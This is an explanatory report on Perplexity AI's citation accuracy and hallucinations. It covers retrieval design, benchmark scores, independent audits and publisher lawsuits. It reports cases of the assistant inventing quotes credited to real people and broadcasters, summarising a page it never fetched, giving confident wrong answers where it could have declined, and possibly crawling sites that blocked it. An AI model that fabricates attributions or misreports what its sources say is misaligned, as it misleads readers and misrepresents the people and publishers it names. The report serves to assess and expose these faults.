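# Perplexity AI: accuracy, hallucination and citation reliability

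## How does Perplexity tie its answers to sources, and what does it promise?

Perplexity is an answer engine. It replies to a question with a written answer and numbered links to sources, whereas a conventional search engine returns a list of results. The San Francisco company behind it opened the service in December 2022, seven days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Fortune, ChatGPT at first had no access to the web and could not cite anything, and citations were much of what set Perplexity apart. Anyone can open a link and check whether the page supports the sentence, and researchers and journalists have been doing this in bulk since 2023.

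Their tests cover several products sold under one name, and the underlying models change, so a score for one version in one year is weak evidence about another. Perplexity has a free version, a Pro subscription at $20 a month and, since July 2025, a Max plan at $200, according to Taskade's *What Is Perplexity AI?*. Deep Research, which Willison (2025) dates to 14 February 2025, spends longer gathering pages and returns a report. Software developers use Perplexity through a programming interface (API), for which the company launched its own Sonar models in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches Sonar API for building applications with search capabilities* (2025). Sonar comes in basic and Pro editions, and a Deep Research edition was available by April 2025, according to the documentation in LlamaIndex's *Perplexity*. Deep Research probably began on a customized version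 of DeepSeek's R1, based on The Decoder's *Perplexity uses Deepseek-R1 to offer Deep Research 10 times cheaper than OpenAI*. A year later it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

### From question to footnote

Perplexity uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents and giving them to a language model to use in its answer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*, from June 2024, Perplexity's chief executive explains that the software searches for pages that match the query, extracts the relevant paragraphs and passes them to the model with an instruction to write a concise answer with footnotes.

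In *How Perplexity Actually Picks Sources (I Read the Stream, Not the Answers)*, search-marketing consultant Mohanadasan (2026) recorded the raw data that Perplexity sends to the browser while it answers. The eight captures in June 2026 and three repeats in July all came from one Pro account in Dubai. That is far too few to trust any percentage, but enough to show which steps exist.

A classifier first sorts the query by topic and intent. Perplexity then searches the web. In most of the June captures, it searched with the user's words almost unchanged, so a wrong name or false assumption in the query may end up in the search.

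Perplexity searches an index that it built in advance. Some results had dates from 2021, so an answer can miss a correction that a publisher made last week. The pages it finds can also change between searches. Mohanadasan's tracker page *Perplexity* (2026) records that the same question about kettlebells, asked twice within minutes, returned 30 sources and then 15, with 14 in common. If the right page is missing, the model has to use a related one, perhaps a copy on another site or an article about a similar event. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) compared how eight AI search engines cite news articles.

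Next, Perplexity picks passages. Its index splits documents into smaller units and ranks each one against the query, according to AiNews. An extract can easily leave out a sentence that qualifies it. Deep Research also opens a few pages and reads them in full. In Mohanadasan's capture, those pages dominated the result, with one comparison article supplying 20 of the report's 30 citation markers. Perplexity had retrieved 15 sources for that report, so the length of a source list is a poor guide to how many pages an answer relies on.

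The cited page itself may be wrong. Grounding, which means basing an answer on retrieved documents rather than on what the model learned in training, does not prevent this, because a model that follows a bad page closely will repeat its errors. When the bad page is AI-generated, the result is a second-hand hallucination. The publisher of a page may also have a product to sell. When Mohanadasan asked for a comparison of Ahrefs and Semrush, two rival marketing tools, the answer cited ahrefs.com more than any other domain. By July 2026 Perplexity had begun to attach notes to some sources on what each site is credible about, but 14 of the 40 citations in one answer were still to YouTube, which had no such note.

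Then the model writes, and it can depart from the page. A hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that is false or has no basis in its sources, and it can be quite small. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, reproduce an answer crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with "the first direct image of an exoplanet". The NASA page behind the link was about researchers using Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The wording is close and the claim is a different one. Rewording leaves room for this kind of drift. Among the four engines that Liu and colleagues tested in early 2023, those that stuck closest to the wording of their sources tended to have the more accurate citations, and Perplexity stuck least close of the four. (Four engines is not many to draw a line through.)

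The model also writes the citation numbers. Srinivas said it adds footnotes "because it's been instructed to do so". It can put a number on the wrong sentence, or put one number after two sentences without showing which one the page supports. The process Srinivas described has no later step that checks each sentence against its cited page.

A link does not prove that the sentence came from the linked page. The model was trained on a great deal of text, much of it on the same subjects as the pages it retrieves. It can write a sentence from that training and attach the citation number of a page on roughly the same topic. If the page happens to support the sentence, a reader can't tell that the model didn't use it. As Nelson Liu said in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), "It's not clear how often these models directly rely on what was retrieved".

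When a Perplexity answer contains an error, it is hard to tell without opening the sources whether the model or a retrieved page introduced it. The Decoder describes a Perplexity report that wrongly credited Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, with the paper that called them "stochastic parrots". The model may have made the connection on its own, since the paper fits Marcus's views, or a retrieved page may have already contained the error.

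### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues used two numbers to measure how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose Perplexity answers a question about a new tax law with ten statements and 12 citations, and a checker opens every link. The cited pages fully support seven of the ten statements, so citation recall is 7/10, or 70%. Nine of the 12 citations support their statement, so citation precision is 9/12, or 75%. The two numbers differ because a statement can have several citations or none. In this example, five of the supported statements could have one good citation each and the other two could have two each, while one unsupported statement has no citation and the other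 two share the three bad ones.

An engine could raise its recall at the expense of precision by citing a huge number of pages after every sentence, or raise its precision at the expense of recall by citing a source only for its safest sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore also combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, which is about 72% for the tax answer. If two pages each support a different half of a sentence, both citations count towards precision, but a page that supports half a sentence doesn't count if no other page supports the rest.

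Liu and colleagues say explicitly that both measures assess whether a reader can verify a statement, not whether it is true. An answer that accurately copies a hoax and links to it scores 100% on both. A true statement without a link lowers recall, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", because they expect a source for every statement about the world.

### What the company has promised

Srinivas traces the citations to the company's first months, when the founders connected GPT-3.5 to their office chat, asked it about health insurance and got wrong answers. They borrowed a remedy from academic writing. Srinivas said in the 2024 interview that the way to make a chatbot accurate is to force it to "only say things that it can find on the internet", and to find them in multiple sources. This seems a fair account of the design, but it is too strong as a guarantee, because a model can fail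 to follow an instruction and false claims can also be found on the internet.

Srinivas went further in a January 2024 blog post, quoted by Contrary Research, offering "reliable answers to any question with complete sources and citations included". He called accuracy and transparency prerequisites for AI-powered search, and told users that they no longer needed to click on different links and compare answers. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the others, because a citation protects only readers who click on it.

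By June 2024 Srinivas, the chief executive, was more guarded. He conceded that some answers contained hallucinations and that a "long tail" of such cases would remain, but said they would "drop exponentially" as the models and the index improved. The company has not offered an error rate to check this forecast against. When Deep Research came out in February 2025, The Decoder noted that Perplexity, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not answered its regular inquiries about whether they study error rates systematically and how high those rates are.

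### SimpleQA and the newer benchmarks

Perplexity publishes benchmark scores, and for its early products the main one was SimpleQA. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI built this set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and described it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Each question has a single answer that should not change over time, and the human writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. An automatic grader compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Citations don't affect the grade, so a correct answer that links to an irrelevant page is still marked correct.

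When Perplexity launched the Sonar API in January 2025, it reported F-scores of 0.858 for Sonar Pro and 0.773 for basic Sonar, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity adds source citation to its Sonar API for better search capabilities*. The F-score combines the share of all questions that a system answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. For Deep Research, launched a month later, the commonly cited figure is 93.9%, but sources differ on who produced it. SkillBench's *Perplexity Deep Research*, a directory entry, credits it to an independent test by the company Helicone, while The Decoder's launch report treats the SimpleQA results as Perplexity's own. The exact figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

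The Decoder called Perplexity's comparison with models that had no web access misleading, and that seems right. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right in the original paper without web access, whereas Perplexity can look the answers up. The answers are available online because the question writers had to supply a supporting web page for each question, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of them. The January results also included a fairer comparison, with Google models that had search switched on, and Sonar Pro scored higher than they did.

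A high SimpleQA score is decent evidence that Perplexity can find a short, settled fact. The score has little room to rise, since Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's items are faulty. But the benchmark doesn't cover breaking news, because every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023. Wei and colleagues also left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long answers full of facts, like those Deep Research produces.

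The company's newer results come closer to that use. It announced an upgraded Deep Research on 4 February 2026, in a post that TestingCatalog reproduces. Srinivas said it led Google DeepMind's DeepSearchQA leaderboard with 79.5% accuracy, ahead of Moonshot's K2.5 (77.1%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (76.1%), according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Deep Research Advanced Version Launched, Offers Accuracy and Higher Usage Limits*. Perplexity also released its own benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), which consists of 100 research tasks adapted from real requests to Deep Research. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, with an average of 39 criteria, and another AI model judged each report against it.

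Perplexity came first. How far ahead, and with what score, depends on the judge:

| System | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (on Opus 4.6) | 50.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 42.7% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 37.8% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI's o3 Deep Research | 31.7% | 52.1% | 49.4% |

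Perplexity won on its own benchmark, which is a reason for suspicion, though some of the design worked against it. The tasks started from requests where users had shown they were unhappy with an earlier answer, and the experts had to revisit any checklist on which Perplexity scored above 90%. Perplexity beat the same Claude model with ordinary web search under all three judges, but its lead ranged from about 11 points down to about five, depending on the judge.

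With Gemini as judge, Perplexity's best scores were 90.3% for presentation, 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citation quality. Most of the accuracy criteria list facts that a good report must state correctly. A report loses points for omitting these facts as well as for getting them wrong, so the score doesn't mean that a third of its statements are false. The citation score depends mainly on whether a report cites primary documents, not on whether each link supports its sentence.

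In *DRBench Pro*, an outside benchmark from November 2026, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered more of the required material than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, reversing the order in *DRACO*. Both results may well be right, because *DRBench Pro* tested the Sonar edition, while *DRACO* tested the system behind Perplexity's own website, running on Claude.

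## How often do its citations lead to the right page and support the claim?

In early 2023, when Perplexity was a few months old, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four engines and paid 34 people to read the answers and open the links. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Perplexity's citations fully supported 68.7% of its sentences, the highest citation recall of the four. Of its citations, 72.7% supported the sentence they were attached to, a citation precision well below Bing Chat's 89.5%.

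Averaged over the four engines, recall was 63.4% for Google queries with a short factual answer but 44.3% for the essay questions, whose answers usually aren't stated on any page. Before checking any links, raters still gave Perplexity's answers 4.56 out of 5 for being helpful and informative.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each query asked for the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and URL. The task should have been easy, because every excerpt brought up the original article in the first three results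 of an ordinary Google search.

The researchers graded each reply by hand on whether it had the right article, publisher and URL. (They asked for the date but didn't grade it.) They used six labels:

- **Correct:** all three were right.
- **Correct but incomplete:** some were right and the rest were missing.
- **Partially incorrect:** some were right and others wrong.
- **Completely incorrect:** all three were wrong or missing.
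- **Not provided:** the tool gave no information.
- **Crawler blocked:** the publisher tells the tool's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it, to stay away.

The free version of Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its 200 queries, the lowest error rate of the eight tools tested. Grok 3 was wrong on 94%, and the tools together were wrong on more than 60%.

These rates seem to include partially incorrect answers. According to TechSpot, 57% of ChatGPT Search's answers were completely incorrect, while Columbia Journalism Review counts 134 of its 200 answers, or 67%, as wrong. The rates also depend on how often a tool declines to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined 104 of the 200 queries and gave 66 completely incorrect answers, 14 partially incorrect ones and 16 fully correct ones. Its error rate is 83% over the 96 queries it answered but 40% over all 200, which is close enough to Perplexity's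 rate that the gap could easily be chance.

Perplexity Pro declines less often than the free version, which also explains why it gave more correct answers yet had a higher error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the free version gets 110 excerpts right and 74 wrong and declines 16, while Pro gets 115 right and 83 wrong and declines two. Pro has answered 14 more queries, five of them correctly and nine incorrectly. Columbia Journalism Review attributes the real result mainly to Pro's tendency to give a definite wrong answer instead of declining. Whether Pro is the better product depends on whether the reader checks its links. Someone who opens every link loses a minute to a wrong answer, but someone who doesn't may credit an article to the wrong newspaper.

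A tool can also identify the right article but link to the wrong copy. Pro linked to syndicated versions on other sites for three of the ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, a news site that was one of Perplexity's partners. The free version linked to an unofficial copy for one excerpt. This is less serious than naming the wrong article, because the reader can still find the passage, but a copy may lack later corrections, and the Tribune loses the visit. Time magazine, another partner, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately, although neither version of Perplexity got all ten Time excerpts right. More than half of the replies from Gemini and Grok 3 had invented or broken URLs, which were far less common in replies from the other tools, including Perplexity.

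Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it using robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers to keep out. Perplexity says it respects these files. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled articles in National Geographic, which also blocks Perplexity and has no deal with it. Perplexity may have ignored the file, as the developer Robb Knight and the magazine Wired reported in 2024 that it had done, or it may have found the passages in other publications that quoted the articles. The Tow Center could not tell from outside which had happened. Perplexity did not respond to the Tow Center's questions about National Geographic or to its request for comment on the study.

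If publishers blocked Pro from the articles behind 90 of its 200 excerpts, then for nearly half the test the right reply may have been that it couldn't find the article. Some of its errors would then come from answering when it should have declined, which is a different fault from misreading a page. But Perplexity also failed on some excerpts from publishers that didn't block it, so blocking doesn't explain all the errors.

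The 37% figure is weak evidence of how often a typical footnote is wrong, because few people paste a passage into Perplexity to ask where it came from. In this test the engine had to find one particular page, whereas for an ordinary question it can draw on any of many pages. The Tow Center also ran each excerpt only once per tool and expected that a second run would give different outputs. With 200 queries, chance alone could move the figure by about seven points either way. The result is still good evidence that Perplexity, as of February 2025, often named the wrong source when it could have declined to answer.

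### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

For ordinary questions, testing the citations means comparing each sentence with the pages listed under the answer. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) did this for Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat. The researchers, most of them at the software company Salesforce, first recruited 21 participants, most of whom had a PhD or were working towards one. Each participant spent 90 minutes comparing one of the engines with Google, with seven participants assigned to each engine. They asked questions from their own fields, where they could recognize a bad answer, and questions on disputed topics, such as whether zoos should exist.

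All 21 participants reported misattributed or misinterpreted sources, and 18 complained of claims with no citation. One participant said a statement was true but didn't seem to be in the source. These counts cover the three engines together, and seven people are too few to rank Perplexity against the other two.

Participants in the sessions also rarely checked the sources. Perplexity displayed five sources each time and cited an average of 2.6 of them. Participants opened an average of 1.3 sources when using Perplexity and 3.8 when using Google. Across the three engines, they opened 0.5 sources when the question leaned towards their own opinion and 1.7 when it leaned the other way. Readers are therefore most likely to miss a bad citation when they already agree with the claim.

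In August 2024, Venkit and colleagues asked the three engines 303 questions from these sessions. Software split each answer into statements and downloaded the listed pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each page supported each statement. About 30% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support on any listed page. More than half of its citations pointed to a page that didn't support the sentence, compared with about a third for YouChat and Bing.

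Perplexity's two figures are consistent because one measures whether any listed source supports a statement, and the other measures whether the cited source does. If an answer lists three pages and only the second supports a certain sentence, a "3" after that sentence is a wrong citation, but the statement still counts as supported. The audit found that engines often list the right page but cite another one. A reader who checks only the cited page might conclude that Perplexity made the claim up, even though another listed page supports it.

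The 2024 result can't be safely compared with the 72.7% precision that Liu and colleagues measured, so it doesn't establish that Perplexity got worse. More than half of the 2024 questions were leading ones, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which push an engine to argue a side whether or not its pages support it. Liu and colleagues also found lower precision on debate topics, but only by a few points. The difference in judges probably matters more. Liu and colleagues used people, while the 2024 study used GPT-4o, whose verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 test cases, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The 2024 study's software also failed to open about 15% of the pages and left them out, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall could look unsupported.

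The finding that Perplexity often cites the wrong page seems fairly solid, since people checking by hand had found the same problem. The exact share of wrong citations is much less certain. Readers also can't judge an answer by its tone, because more than 90% of Perplexity's answers used very confident language, on disputed topics as much as on technical ones.

### The puzzling figures for Deep Research

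Several of the same researchers later audited the longer reports that deep research tools produce. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, used the same 303 questions, with GPT-5 as the default judge, and dated their results 27 August 2025. Perplexity's numbers look terrible:

| Tool | Citations per statement | Relevant statements with no support on any listed page | Citations that support their statement |
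|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 1.4 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 0.8 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.2 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The audit reported that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports had no support in the reports' own sources. This figure is hard to believe because it doesn't fit with the others. An average report had about 30 statements, of which 22.5%, or roughly seven, were relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those had no support, there would be about one supported relevant statement in every six reports. But each report also had about six citations, and 58% of them, or between three and four, supposedly pointed to a page that supports the statement. Accurate citations have to be attached to supported statements, so there should be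 far more supported statements than the 97.5% figure implies.

The mismatch is unlikely to be due mainly to accurate citations belonging to statements that the judge classed as irrelevant, since the judge's instructions describe sentences with a citation as almost always relevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem, which suggests a fault in the measurement rather than something peculiar to Perplexity. The software that copied reports from the browser may have missed many of the citations. One citation for every five statements is very few for a product built around footnotes, and the single Deep Research report that Mohanadasan captured in 2026 had 30 citation markers. This is a guess, but the 97.5% shouldn't count for much until somebody explains the mismatch.

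GPT-5 scored far better under the same process, which is some evidence that Perplexity's reports were less well supported. This evidence is limited because it is unclear whether the software copied citations equally well from both websites.

*DeepTRACE* also reports results for Perplexity's ordinary search mode, but these may not be new. The average of 18.8 statements per answer is the same as in the 2024 audit. The agreement between the judge and human annotators is also the same, at 0.62, even though the default judge had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It would be unwise to treat these results as a second measurement, taken a year later, that confirms the first.

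### Smaller tests from 2026

An answer can also fail by having no citations. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a comparison of the sources that AI search tools show their users, found at least one citation for 74.5% of queries to Perplexity, with an average of 5.7 per query. The share was 97.0% for OpenAI's search tool and 57.8% for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Averages for citation accuracy leave out answers without citations, because there is nothing in them to check.

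*Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) tested AI tools for academic research. Perplexity returned 68 different sources, and a human reviewer judged 15 of them usable. ChatGPT returned nine, of which seven were usable, and You.com returned 23, of which 19 were. Perplexity found about twice as many usable sources as ChatGPT, but the researcher would have had to sort through 53 others to find them. The reviewer judged whether a source suited the research task, so a rejected page may still have supported the sentence that cited it.

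In September 2026 a little-known firm called Haus Research reported that 34.7% of 1,826 citations from Perplexity's Sonar API led to pages that would not open or lacked the cited figure. It counted only 14.4% of claims as failures, because a claim passed if any one of its cited pages contained the figure. Both percentages come from a second-hand account by the Japanese site TechFeed. Many of the failed links went to gated sites such as Crunchbase and Reuters, which may have blocked only the automated checker. Commenters on Hacker News wrote that Haus's website was a day old and that they couldn't trace its named leaders.

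## Does it misquote people or misreport what publishers said?

Perplexity sometimes credits real people or named publishers with statements they didn't make. This misattribution can do harm even if nobody opens a link, because a familiar name makes a claim easier to believe. The best-known early cases date from June 2024.

### Fake quotes and a false accusation

*Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Perplexity made up quotations from two real people when an Associated Press reporter asked it to write about the lack of marijuana on the Massachusetts island of Martha's Vineyard. The quotations appeared in a 465-word response that looked like a news article. One of the people quoted, a former elected official in the island town of Chilmark, told the AP, "I never said that."

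The reporter had used a feature called Writing, which generated text without searching the web. Srinivas called it a "minor use case", meant for composing essays and correcting grammar, and said it was more prone to hallucinations because it wasn't connected to the search system. His reply is partly fair, because the fake quotes came from a language model working without sources and so are weak evidence about the answer engine. But the text came from a company known for its citations, and it had no links for a reader to check.

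Five days later WIRED published *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine* (Mehrotra and Marchman, 2024), which tested the main chatbot, which does search the web. Reporters entered the headlines of dozens of WIRED articles and asked about their subjects. Some of the summaries were close paraphrases, and others were wrong. Perplexity's summary of one article ended with a drone following a man who had stolen truck tires. In the article he had stolen an ax, and the citation led to a 13-year-old WIRED story about GPS trackers. After further prompts, Perplexity stated that WIRED had reported that a particular California police officer stole two bicycles from a garage. WIRED had not reported this, and the officer's department confirmed that he hadn't done it.

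The reporters also made a web page containing one sentence, "I am a reporter with WIRED", and asked Perplexity to summarize it. The server logs showed no sign of a visit. Perplexity responded with a story about a girl called Amelia who follows glowing mushrooms through a magical forest. When a reporter challenged this, the chatbot generated an apology for not having read the page. The logs are convincing evidence that it hadn't, but the apology adds little because the reporter had already told it about the logs.

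In another test, a server that Mehrotra and Marchman linked to Perplexity did visit a new website as soon as a reporter asked for a summary. Perplexity therefore seems to have read some pages on request and not others. The reporters concluded that it sometimes inferred what an article said from its web address and from fragments held by search engines. They argued that it would have no reason to make things up if it had the article. That argument is too strong, because a model can also misreport a text it has been given.

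Srinivas told WIRED that its questions reflected "a deep and fundamental misunderstanding" of how Perplexity and the internet work, but did not dispute the specifics. He also said the company had been upfront that answers would not always be accurate. Neither news organization measured how common these errors were.

### Two rounds of tests by broadcasters

The BBC provided the first counts. In December 2024 it put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and its journalists rated 362 responses. Owen (2025), writing for Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, reports that 51% had significant issues. Of the quotes the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article. Both figures cover all four assistants together. Perplexity's errors included misquoting a statement that the singer Liam Payne's family made after his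 death.

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 responses, 681 of them from Perplexity, without knowing which assistant had produced each one. They could mark "some issues" or "significant issues" on each criterion. For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

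| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Responses with a direct quote | Of those, significant quote issue | Of those, lesser quote issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 311 of 681 | 11% (33) | 26% (80) |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 262 of 678 | 11% (28) | 25% (65) |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 190 of 675 | 4% (8) | 23% (43) |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 290 of 675 | 20% (59) | 36% (103) |

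Perplexity had the lowest overall rate of significant issues in the study and tied with Copilot for the fewest sourcing issues. Sourcing issues include missing links, claims that the cited page doesn't support, and statements about sources that nobody can verify. Across all the assistants, 45% of responses had a significant issue, but that figure is a poor guide to Perplexity because Gemini's higher rate raises the average.

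All four assistants fell between 18% and 22% on accuracy, which includes the accuracy of quotes. Perplexity's sourcing was better, but its answers were not noticeably more accurate.

Leaving quotes aside, journalists found significant inaccuracies in 111 of Perplexity's responses and 135 of ChatGPT's. In 83 of Perplexity's and 61 of ChatGPT's, the errors included a misrepresentation of the broadcaster's own reporting, which the assistant had cited. Among all responses that used the broadcasters' material, the rate of such errors was about 13% for both assistants. Perplexity's count was higher mainly because it used this material more often, in 620 responses against ChatGPT's 469.

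Perplexity's rate of seriously faulty quotes was about the same as ChatGPT's. More than a third of its responses with quotes had some problem with the quotes, serious or minor. Perplexity also quoted more often than the others, and about one in 20 of all its responses had a significant quote issue, compared with roughly one in 80 of Copilot's. The 11% can't be compared with the first round's 13% to show progress, because the first round counted individual quotes and the second counted responses that contained quotes.

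The absolute levels call for caution, partly because the broadcasters were judging how AI companies treat the broadcasters' own work. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the study, states that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. The share of responses with a significant issue also varied widely, from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of that spread probably reflects stricter or more lenient raters, although language and the availability of sources may matter too. The comparison between assistants is more trustworthy, since every broadcaster rated all four and a strict rater would mark all of them down.

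Each question also began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which most people wouldn't add and which may have led Perplexity to credit the named broadcaster more often than it otherwise would have. On the other hand, the broadcasters didn't choose questions to make the assistants fail, and the set included easy ones such as "Who is the Pope?". Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers also lifted the blocks for the test, so blocking can't explain these errors, though it might explain some of those in the Tow Center study.

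### Three quotes about a strike

The EBU report reproduces a Perplexity answer from 29 May 2025 that contained three quotes, all of them faulty. The BBC had asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors went on strike. This was one of the BBC's additional questions, so the percentages above don't include it.

One altered quote came from Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union. In the BBC article, Graham said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It kept the figure but replaced most of the words around it. The meaning is close, though "mitigation" might cover things other than money, and Graham, as a union leader in a pay dispute, presumably chose "savage" deliberately.

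The BBC found neither of the other two quotes in the cited articles or anywhere else. Perplexity quoted the union as calling the new proposals an "assault on wages and working conditions", and a Birmingham City Council spokesperson as saying that the council had taken measures to support the employees affected. The council quote is arguably the worst of the three because it also makes a factual claim about what the council had done.

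All three had citation numbers that linked to real, relevant BBC articles, so a reader would have had to search the linked page for the exact words to notice the problem.

The Graham quote looks like a paraphrase put inside quotation marks. The loose rewording that Liu and colleagues noticed in 2023 could produce altered quotes, but this is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the two quotes that had no original to paraphrase.

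Rewording can also change what a quote means. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Perplexity gave a quote with no named speaker that ended by saying the membership criteria "remain unmet". The ZDF article had quoted the European Parliament as saying the criteria "are not up for negotiation", which states the Parliament's position rather than judging Türkiye's record. The American broadcaster NPR found the opposite fault in another answer, which left out the quotation marks that would have separated a source's words from Perplexity's paraphrase.

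### Views and facts credited to the wrong publisher

Perplexity can misreport a publisher without quoting it. When the German broadcaster ARD asked whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator, Perplexity answered that Tagesschau, ARD's news programme, "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal". The cited Tagesschau page contains no such description. The error is easy to miss because many critics do hold this view, but a public broadcaster has a duty to be impartial and would not want the view attributed to it.

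When GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity answered that GPB's website had no information about this, then concluded that, according to the website, Musk had not given one. A publisher that hasn't covered an event has neither confirmed nor denied it. Because the answer included both statements, an attentive reader could notice the error.

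Perplexity can also be wrong about whether coverage exists. It told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, and gave ZDF a similar reply about Vladimir Putin, although both had published articles on those subjects. If Perplexity missed a broadcaster's report that something had happened, and then treated the apparent silence as a denial, it would attribute to the broadcaster the opposite of what it had reported. The EBU report has no example of this combination, but both mistakes occurred separately.

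Some misattributions involve false statements of fact. For example, Perplexity credited Czech Radio with the claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, without linking to any Czech Radio report. The law neither prohibits nor permits it. Someone considering surrogacy could act on that answer.

In a case from Radio France, Perplexity presented satire as fact. Its answer about why people hate Tesla said that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility, a claim it took from a satirical column. A reader who checked the column would have found the claim there, and would have caught the error only by recognizing the satire.

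These errors take time to find. Feedback from the journalists suggests that checking a single response could take several hours, and few ordinary readers would spend that long.

### Did it improve between the two rounds?

The BBC is the only broadcaster with results from both rounds. Its second-round sample had 237 responses, including those to its additional questions. Across the four assistants, the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and about a third of Perplexity's responses still had one. Perplexity improved on sourcing, with significant issues in between 10% and 15% of its responses, but the EBU report found no improvement in its accuracy. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 20% to 29% of its second-round responses for the BBC.

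The unchanged score doesn't establish that Perplexity stayed the same, because the first round tested Perplexity Pro and the second tested the free version. If Pro is more accurate, an unchanged score could mean that Perplexity had improved somewhat, but Pro had the higher error rate in the Tow Center's results. The second round may also have been easier, because the broadcasters had to settle the questions further ahead. That left less room for fast-moving stories, a known weakness of these assistants. The BBC's second-round sample had only about 60 responses per assistant, so even a fairly large change could go unnoticed.

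### Allegations in court

Publishers suing Perplexity in federal court in New York also accuse it of inventing text and attributing it to them. They bring this as a trademark claim, arguing that readers will mistake the false text for the publisher's own work, damaging the value of its name. The examples below are allegations, and each publisher had an obvious reason to pick striking ones.

Dow Jones' *Complaint* (2024), filed jointly with the publisher of the New York Post that October, gives two examples. In the first, a Perplexity Pro user asked for the full text of a Post article. Perplexity allegedly reproduced the first 139 words exactly, then added five paragraphs that were not in the article, without marking where the real text ended.

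The second concerns a paywalled article in the Wall Street Journal, which Dow Jones owns. Asked for key quotes, Perplexity allegedly supplied several, of which only the phrase "limited inventory and production capability" was accurate. Dow Jones says Perplexity had already summarized the same article accurately and in detail. If so, Perplexity may have made up quotes despite having enough of the text to summarize it, which would count against the idea that it invents material only when it lacks an article's text. But it may instead have had only a summary from another site, with no quotes to draw on.

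Perplexity responded in a February 2026 filing that the publishers had manipulated its chatbot to create evidence by repeatedly prompting it to reproduce paywalled articles, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity accuses Dow Jones of manipulating AI results in lawsuit* (2026). This objection is mainly about copying. It somewhat weakens the Post example, since few readers ask for the full text of an article, but it weakens the Journal example much less, because asking for an article's key quotes is normal.

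The New York Times' *Complaint* (2025), filed on 5 December, accuses Perplexity of inventing praise from Wirecutter, the newspaper's product-recommendation site. Someone asked which features Wirecutter liked about the Boppy lounger, a baby product withdrawn from sale after infant deaths, and Perplexity allegedly answered that Wirecutter had praised it. The New York Times says that Wirecutter never reviewed the lounger and that none of the cited sources leads to a Wirecutter review. The question was leading because it assumed that a favourable review existed, but users do ask such questions by mistake, and the right answer was that there was no review. The newspaper also accuses Perplexity of showing its articles with passages missing and not telling readers about the gaps.

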